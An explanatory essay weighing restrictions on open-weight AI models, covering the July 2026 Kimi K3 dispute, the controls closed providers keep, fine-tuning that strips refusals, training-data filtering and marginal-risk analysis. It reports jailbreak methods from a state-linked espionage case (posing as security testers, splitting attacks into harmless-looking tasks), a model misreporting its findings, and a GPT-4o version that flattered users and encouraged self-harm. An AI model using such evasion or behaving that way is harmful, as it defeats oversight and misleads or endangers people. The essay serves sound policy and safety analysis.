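# Restricting open-weight AI models for safety: the arguments for and against

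## What open-weight models are and what restricting them can mean

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Examples include Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays under its developer's control, and customers use it over the internet. Open weights let researchers study the model directly and let firms adapt it and keep their data on their own machines. But the developer cannot see what people do with the model and cannot take it back, so some researchers and officials want to restrict the release or use of the most capable open-weight models.

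### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

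The developer of an open-weight model has to publish a little more than its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces the model can handle), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone can download such a model, but not everyone can run it at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Most people who want to use it will rent computers from a cloud company or pay a firm that hosts the model.

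People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers withhold the training data and code, and many attach conditions that open-source licences do not allow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reserves the term for models that meet the ten established criteria for open-source software, which Meta's Llama 2 did not meet. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially.

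The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven degrees of openness, the first four of which count as closed. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to a model.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing (Google's Flamingo) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application (Midjourney v7) |
| API access | Send it requests from their own software (Claude 4) |
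| API access with fine-tuning | Adapt it as well, through the developer's service (GPT-5) |
| Open-weight | Download it and run it themselves (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study and rerun the training too, within the licence (BLOOM) |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use, modification or sharing |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of new examples. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a university can fine-tune one for a language with few speakers. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and even harmless examples sometimes weaken that training.

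Sources disagree about how hard it is to remove safeguards from the largest models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of doing so for the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the safety organisation Concordia AI. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that users can remove safeguards, but argue that the largest models require so much hardware and skill that the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Both could be right if the main obstacle is skill rather than money. Skill would then be an obstacle only for the first person to remove the safeguards, because others can copy the stripped model like any other file.

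Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to give similar answers, which takes far less computing than training from scratch. The developer does not need the teacher's weights, so a competitor can distil a closed model through its ordinary paid service unless the provider notices and cuts off the account. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Their disputes are about distilling another company's model on a large scale, through fraudulent accounts or against the terms of service.

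### Six policies under one name

The word "restriction" covers at least six policies, and they bind different people.

A ban on release would forbid developers to publish the weights of all models, or of those above some level of ability. CSET quotes the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, as arguing that the risks of openly releasing some highly capable future models might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. A ban has to take effect before a model is released, because hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which deters casual users, but cannot delete the copies already on other people's computers. A national ban also applies only to developers within that country's jurisdiction. This is a problem for the United States because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

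A ban on using foreign models binds customers and hosting companies instead. The US Commerce Department can put a developer on its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with the firms on it. It can also use its powers over technology supply chains, which it used to prohibit the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky's products in 2024 and a category of Chinese technology for connected cars in January 2025. Reuters reported in November 2026 that officials had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen, state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

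Licensing would require a developer to get a government's permission before building or releasing a sufficiently capable model. Mandatory testing would require a model to be checked for dangerous abilities before release. If developers may not release a model that fails, the testing requirement works as a ban on such models. Otherwise, it only provides information. The Just Security essay *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that any model, Chinese or American, open or closed, should have to pass testing before companies could offer it in the American market.

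Under tiered access, the developer or a regulator decides how much access each user gets. A developer might let outside auditors examine the full model, then admit selected organisations, and open it to the public only if these stages reveal nothing alarming. If the last stage is a public download, the tiers stop limiting access because anyone can get the full model.

Finally, a developer can withhold a model voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Such a decision does not bind other developers. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that by September an American developer was reporting that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview.

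It matters which of these policies a speaker means, because the safety argument is mostly about restricting release, while much of what American officials considered in 2026 was about restricting use. A rule that stops Airbnb from running Qwen may reduce dependence on China or keep flawed code out of American products, but it does little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded the weights.

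### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The company conceded on its Kimi blog that K3 still trailed the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, but reported that K3 consistently beat the other models Moonshot had tested. K3 also cost far less to use than comparable American models.

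Axios reported on 20 July 2026, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, that the administration was showing signs it could ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, officials had considered four milder measures: Entity List designations, an advisory against Chinese models, supply-chain rules, and an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had stopped all four, but some of them had left by July 2026.

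Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, then defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation, but he and other officials accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot denied the accusation, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the dates made it unlikely that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 at all. In the same week, British and American government testers found K3's hacking ability well below that of other frontier models, so alarm about K3 went further than the evidence on hacking justified.

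On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, published a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which does not mention China. The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders also need capable models, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask the US government to fund shared computing and datasets, avoid "premature restrictions", and not restrict ordinary distillation. According to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*, 179 start-ups had also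 written to the administration that week to oppose curbs on foreign models.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement the company published on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the K3 weights. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression at home. In his view, whether anyone publishes the weights makes no difference to that risk. His lesser fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks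 or biological attacks, or will not behave as intended. He thinks open weights are potentially riskier here, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a released model. But he argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He added that testing would work only if it were global and included China.

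The two documents agree on more than the publicity around them suggested. Neither side wants a blanket ban, and both would use targeted measures against illicit distillation. They disagree about what should happen before any harm has occurred. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model tested before its release and would use the results to judge whether an open model adds risk.

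The US government has so far not restricted American open models. The White House drew up a voluntary scheme for the government to review closed models before release, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in early August that the scheme's text rules out any reading that would restrict open models once released. Policy on Chinese open models remained unsettled. The first recommendation in the House committees' report of 20 November is to build an American alternative to them.

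Most of the companies involved had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model people run creates demand for them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and the model developers among them already published weights. Lü (2026) adds in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an analysis for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on its own open-weight models, and that Meta's free models undercut the prices its closed rivals can charge. Venture capital firms also signed, and most of the start-ups they fund cannot afford to train a large model.

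OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make their money by selling access to their models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. They would gain if Washington shut out cheap Chinese competitors. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting this, and an unnamed source told Axios that such labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models every three to five months. In his statement, Amodei flatly denied this on Anthropic's behalf. OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they mostly sell closed models, so a company's source of revenue does not reliably predict its position.

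### The argument for restriction

The safety case for restricting release applies only to models with dangerous abilities. It rests on six premises. If the first five are true, restriction prevents some harm, but the sixth is needed to show that this benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

1. Some models give substantial help towards grave harm, such as a biological attack or the sabotage of essential computer systems. The help has to be real assistance to a person who means to do it, which a high score on a test does not by itself establish.
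2. Providers of closed models can prevent or detect much of this misuse, by training models to refuse, filtering requests, watching for suspicious patterns and closing accounts.
3. Release removes those controls for good. The signatories of the July letter grant a good part of this premise, since they accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control.
4. Attackers could not get equal help elsewhere, whether from models already public, from closed models they manage to trick, or from textbooks and search engines. The usual name for what a release adds to all of these is its marginal risk.
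5. Restriction holds the capability back long enough to matter. Some other developer, perhaps in another country, may reach the same level and publish. What restriction buys is then a delay, and defenders have to be able to use it.
6. The harm avoided outweighs what is lost: research, competition, privacy, the defensive use of open models, and the independence of countries and firms that would otherwise have to rely on a few suppliers.

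## What control over access does, and what release gives up

The second and third premises of the argument for restriction are that the provider of a closed model can prevent or detect much misuse, and that it loses this power when it publishes the weights. A provider that keeps the weights on its own computers handles every request and answer, which gives it six main controls.

| Control | What it stops in a closed model | What happens once the weights are public |
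|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Plain requests for harmful help | Users can remove them cheaply |
| Filters on requests and answers | Many disguised requests that the model itself would answer | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Misuse that shows only across many requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Account checks and bans | Known offenders, until they open new accounts | Users need no account |
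| Patches | Further harm from a flaw found after launch | They reach only users who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | All further use | Existing copies keep working |

Refusals are the only control in the table that sits in the weights, so a downloaded model still has them at first. But the model also retains the knowledge needed to answer a harmful request. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models called Inkling, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open model. Before releasing Inkling, it made versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them for dangerous abilities. These versions were comparable to open models already available. Tse and colleagues recommend that every developer of open models judge a model in this way, by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it.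 Tests with the safeguards in place understate the danger, and they understate it more for larger models.

Filters are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. A developer can publish them alongside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says this can be very valuable, although anyone running the model can switch the filters off. An attacker has a reason to do that, unlike a hospital that wants to avoid accidents.

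Refusals and filters often fail even on a provider's own computers. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) looked at developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025. Attackers who had ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time, and the rate had fallen only slightly. Providers respond by adding layers, so that a request that gets past one may fail at the next. A provider also has ten chances to notice a user who needs ten tries to trick a closed model, whereas someone who holds the weights can keep trying in private.

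Patches and withdrawal matter most when a developer discovers a problem late. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone use it.

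A developer that keeps a model's weights closed can still publish them later, but it can't undo a release. Waiting means losing whatever good the open model would have done in the meantime. Release also makes the developer rely heavily on tests done beforehand, even though testers can only use the techniques they know. If someone later finds a better way to adapt the model for harm, or connects it to more powerful tools, the developer can do nothing about the copies already in use.

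Hosting sites keep some control after a model's release because they can take it down. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. The count shows that people routinely remove safeguards and share the results, but not how many of these models could help with a serious attack.

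### Whether monitoring deters attackers

Monitoring may also discourage some people from trying to misuse a model. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argued this in his 2026 essay *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, about an open-weight model that Zhipu had just released. Before its release, an attacker who wanted a model of that strength had to keep opening fake accounts with a closed provider and bypass the model's safeguards. Even if both worked, the provider kept logs that would expose the attacker's techniques, aims and targets if anyone later discovered the attack.

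Saxe thinks that over the previous nine months this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely by themselves. GLM-5.2 removed the risk, because an attacker could run it privately on eight data-centre chips. He expects criminals to start selling one another access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords.

The argument is plausible, but Saxe gives little evidence for it beyond the impression that attackers had held back, and they may have had other reasons for doing so. One reader of the essay wondered why criminals had not already taken up DeepSeek's V4 models, which were open and seemed powerful enough, and guessed that such large models were too difficult to run. If so, fear of the logs was only part of what held attackers back, and some of them will find GLM-5.2 too difficult to run as well.

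Monitoring can catch misuse of a closed model even when it has failed to deter it, as the best-documented case shows. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how, in mid-September 2025, the company caught a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

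Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

The operators got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of security firms testing defences and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic noticed only because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its filters for cyberattacks and started work on earlier detection.

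Both sides can use this case. A closed model did most of the work in real intrusions, and its provider stepped in only after some of them had succeeded. The group presumably knew that Anthropic kept records but went ahead, so logging does not deter everyone. A state agency may have less to fear from exposure than a criminal who could go to prison. But if the group had run an open model on its own machines, no provider would have seen the requests. Discovery would have depended on the victims' own defences, and nobody would have had a central record to work out whom to warn.

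Anthropic has since found much more misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including, according to CyberScoop, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. All these figures come from the company and cover only the misuse it noticed, so they don't show what share of misuse it catches or how many attackers stayed away for fear of being caught. The second premise is that providers can stop or detect "much" misuse, but so far the public evidence establishes only that they detect some, including some serious misuse.

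Saxe thinks it is too late for governments to restrict open models. He wants defenders to have wider access to the best closed models, even if some attackers also get access, partly because providers monitor those models around the clock.

### How much of the weakness closed models share

Opponents of restriction object that closed models are not secure either. Attackers use prompts to get around their safeguards, may steal the models, and can sometimes retrain them through the provider's own service. These attacks all narrow the difference between open and closed models, some more than others.

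Of the ways around a provider's controls, tricking the model does the least to reduce the safety advantage of closed models over open ones. An attacker who fools a closed model gets help until the provider notices, and may have to start again when the provider updates its filters, whereas an attacker has to remove an open model's refusals only once.

Theft is more serious, because a thief who copied the weights of a closed model would escape all of its provider's controls. In its July statement, Anthropic quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that "authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes, though the quoted passage does not name a stolen model. A foreign intelligence service is a likely thief, and a closed model's protection against one depends on its developer's computer security. But the service would have good reason to keep the weights to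 itself. If it did, closure would still keep them from the far larger number of people who could never steal them.

Distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on another model's outputs, is a slower way to get around restrictions on a closed model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs it accuses of copying its models. When a lab distils a closed model and publishes its own weights, some of the abilities the first provider was guarding become available to everyone. This weakens the case for keeping models closed more than secret theft does, although the distilled model arrives later and may be less capable than the original.

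The objection with the most technical support is that fine-tuning a closed model through its provider's own service can also weaken its refusals. Casper and colleagues point out that several studies that used fine-tuning to bring out harmful behaviour did so through such services. As far as refusals go, a closed model that customers can fine-tune may therefore be little safer than an open one.

A provider that lets customers fine-tune its model can still monitor them, run its filters and cut them off. For that reason, Thinking Machines, which sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, ranks the risk of fine-tuning access above that of ordinary access and below that of published weights. The company has a commercial interest in that ranking, but the reasoning seems sound, because customers can change how the hosted model behaves but can't run it unobserved.

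Open models are sometimes supervised too, since companies that host them can check and monitor their customers much as a closed provider does. Tse and colleagues regard these companies and the download sites as the main points of control that remain after release. Such supervision helps with careless users and unskilled criminals, but an attacker with money can rent hardware directly or look for a host that does not check its customers.

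### Building safety into the weights

Releasing a model's weights removes the controls around it, so some researchers have tried to change the knowledge in the model itself. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals reveals much less.

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough published test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One model learned from all the text. For the others, a program first searched every document for terms linked to biological threats and flagged those with enough of them to need a closer look, fewer than 10% of the total. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small language model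 checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and the harmless ones were put back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. They first removed some questions, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the full test, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder version, where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

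Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on relevant scientific text. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models protected by earlier methods could withstand. This is a big improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a well-funded group could do much more training.

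Filtering, however careful, also can't stop a model from using a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A second defence, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics, and this stopped the models from using the supplied text. But every defence the researchers tested, alone or combined, failed when they both trained a model further and supplied the text.

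How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can find the dangerous documents could read them without a model. This is a fair point about facts stated plainly in a paper. It is less convincing when the attacker needs help understanding a difficult paper or working out why a procedure went wrong, since a generally capable model might help with that even if its training data didn't cover the subject. The same limit is useful to a closed provider, which can filter the model for everyone and let vetted biologists connect it to a database of the missing material.

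The results also may not carry over to other models and subjects. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to chance, and preserved useful abilities. Casper and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which one form of filtering had no effect on gpt-oss. They conclude from the research so far that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness. Computer security may be especially difficult, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

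How well filtering protects depends on whether a model has to read dangerous knowledge or can work it out. Thinking Machines suggests that much of the relevant biology consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model could not work out by reasoning alone. It concedes that a sufficiently capable model might rederive some of what the filter removed. If so, filtering will protect less as models improve. Teaching the model false biology, a seemingly stronger alternative, has not worked so far. O'Brien and colleagues found that it had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and that the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

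Other researchers start with a finished model and try to make it resistant to tampering. Many use "unlearning", further training meant to erase dangerous knowledge. Results have been poor. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques. Tse and colleagues explain that unlearning tends to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it, and warn that the usual tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it require substantial resources. But only the first group needs those resources, since others can copy its altered model. The same is true once someone has trained the missing knowledge into a filtered model.

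Filtering also leaves the developer with one model that has one fixed set of abilities. To serve both virologists and the general public, the developer would have to train two models, which is too expensive at the frontier. The research company AE Studio and Anthropic have been looking for a cheaper way. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, GRAM, which adds a small module of extra weights for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about virology, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the text, but the training mostly adjusts the module and sometimes leaves the general weights untouched. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete afterwards.

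Roland and colleagues first tried this on two million short children's stories sorted by topic. When they deleted the module for one topic, the model performed almost the same as one trained without those stories. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on ordinary text and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. A model treated with an unlearning method regained the knowledge almost completely. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, which would otherwise each need a separate run.

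GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, which is encouraging because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. In another experiment, with models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting the virology module had a greater effect on larger models. However, the researchers measured this effect by finding how early in its training an ordinary model of the same size had been equally good at virology. Absolute ability is what matters to an attacker, and the larger models still had more of it in virology than the smaller ones did.

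Anthropic stresses in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that this work is at an early stage. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out real tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. A model without its virology module also resembles a filtered one, so a user could presumably get around the gap in the same way, by supplying the missing text.

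Anthropic mentioned modular training in its July statement as a promising way to make open models safer. A developer could delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. But the method offers more to a closed provider, which can turn a module on for a vetted laboratory, watch how the laboratory uses it, and turn it off. An open developer could not turn off a module after publishing it.

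## Marginal risk: what a release adds to dangers that already exist

The fourth premise of the argument for restriction is that attackers could not get equal help elsewhere. Testing it means comparing two worlds, one in which the developer publishes the weights and one in which it does not. The difference in expected harm between them is the marginal risk of the release:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

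Expected harm is the probability of each kind of harm multiplied by its severity, added over all the kinds. Suppose the chance of a certain attack this year is 10 in 10,000 without the release and 12 in 10,000 with it. The release then adds 2 in 10,000, and the total of 12 in 10,000 is usually called the absolute risk. This is a 20% increase, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much harm is at stake. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

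The result also depends on the baseline, meaning what would be available without the release. A new open model might add a lot to what someone could do with a search engine, less to what they could get by tricking a closed model, and nothing to what an equally capable open model already gives them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other baselines that AI companies use, such as human performance, the company's own previous model and the technology of some past year. For the fourth premise, the right baseline is everything an attacker could already get on the day of release.

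### The six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) divided the comparison into six steps, adapted from how security specialists analyse threats to computer systems. Some of the researchers worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. The paper tries the method on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, made without consent |
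|---|---|---|
| 1. The threat: who would misuse the model, and how | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had free tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist, and one bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms take down known images, but the software is everywhere |
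| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can now make images of specific people, and several have |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | The models run on a phone, so only the specialised versions and the images can be policed |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models already released, whatever later ones are like |

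Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images. Nobody can recall the weights after release in either case, so that alone doesn't determine how dangerous a release is. However, the low rating dates from February 2024. By September 2026 an American developer was reporting that an open model from Zhipu could build complete exploits, so the fourth row of the table would now need updating.

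Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It covers only dangers that someone has already thought of, and they left out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. It also gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, so a developer who has completed all six steps must still decide whether to release the model.

### A study without a control group

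Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had added risk, but did not call them wrong. One of the six shows why the baseline matters. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked whether open models would help someone obtain a pandemic virus.

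Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from complete beginners in biology to graduate students. They asked each one to play a bioterrorist who wants the 1918 influenza virus and admits it. The participants could search the web and put requests to two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model. The original almost always refused, while the version that outsiders had fine-tuned to remove its refusals nearly always tried to help.

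Nobody obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours allowed, though one person came very close. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful than the original. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, no matter how good their safeguards were.

The study is good evidence that removing safeguards is cheap, since the altered version cost about $200 to make, while the original cost millions to train. But the study could not measure what the model added to the internet, because no comparison group had internet access without the model. Suppose ten people with a model find a fact. If nine people in a group of the same size find it with a search engine, the model has added little, but if only one does, it has added a great deal. The study's results fit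 either case. Kapoor and colleagues note that accurate information about dangerous pathogens is already on the internet.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that a model can be dangerous without revealing anything secret. It saves the user from searching many pages, explains difficult papers to a beginner, and makes a project look feasible, which may lead more people to try. This is plausible, but it is a claim about marginal risk, and testing it requires the kind of control group their study lacked. Two later trials with such a group found no significant gain from the models of the time.

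The study did have a baseline, though its critics wanted a different one. Gopal and colleagues used the original Llama's refusals to represent a future closed model with nearly perfect safeguards. Compared with such a model, a release adds everything the released model can do. Real closed models have weaker safeguards, and attackers have other sources, so this comparison gives an upper limit on what the release adds.

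### The NTIA report and what has changed since

While researchers argued about this, the US government was working out its own position. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in 2024.

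NTIA assessed marginal risk, which the law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes as the risks specific to open weights, separate from the risks of AI in general. In a fact sheet of 30 July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch actively for new risks but not to restrict the weights of "currently available systems".

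The advice therefore covered the models of mid-2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Open models, meanwhile, are now only months behind the best closed ones. NTIA's conclusion may still be right, but its 2024 evidence can't show that it holds for the models of 2026.

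President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the White House's 2026 voluntary scheme excludes restrictions on open models once released. British and American government testers did examine Kimi K3 in July 2026, the sort of monitoring NTIA had recommended. But monitoring can lead to action only if someone has decided which findings would justify it. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) observes that official bodies recognise restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

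### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI has applied this reasoning to one of its own releases. Before the company published the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger one (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had expertise in training models and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

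To simulate that attacker, the researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models that attackers could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and those of OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving a novice enough help to create a known biological threat.

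In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin. Without the extra training and the browser, gpt-oss was matched or nearly matched by another open model on most of the tests.

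In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The model still performed worse than o3, and neither completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 provides little evidence about the fourth premise. Wallace and colleagues meant o3 without refusals as an upper bound on the help an attacker could get by tricking o3, and the help attackers actually get could be much less. The lower score for gpt-oss is better read as evidence about absolute risk, since it means the model was still short of a danger level that OpenAI had set in advance. Only the comparison with the open models tests whether attackers already had equal help.

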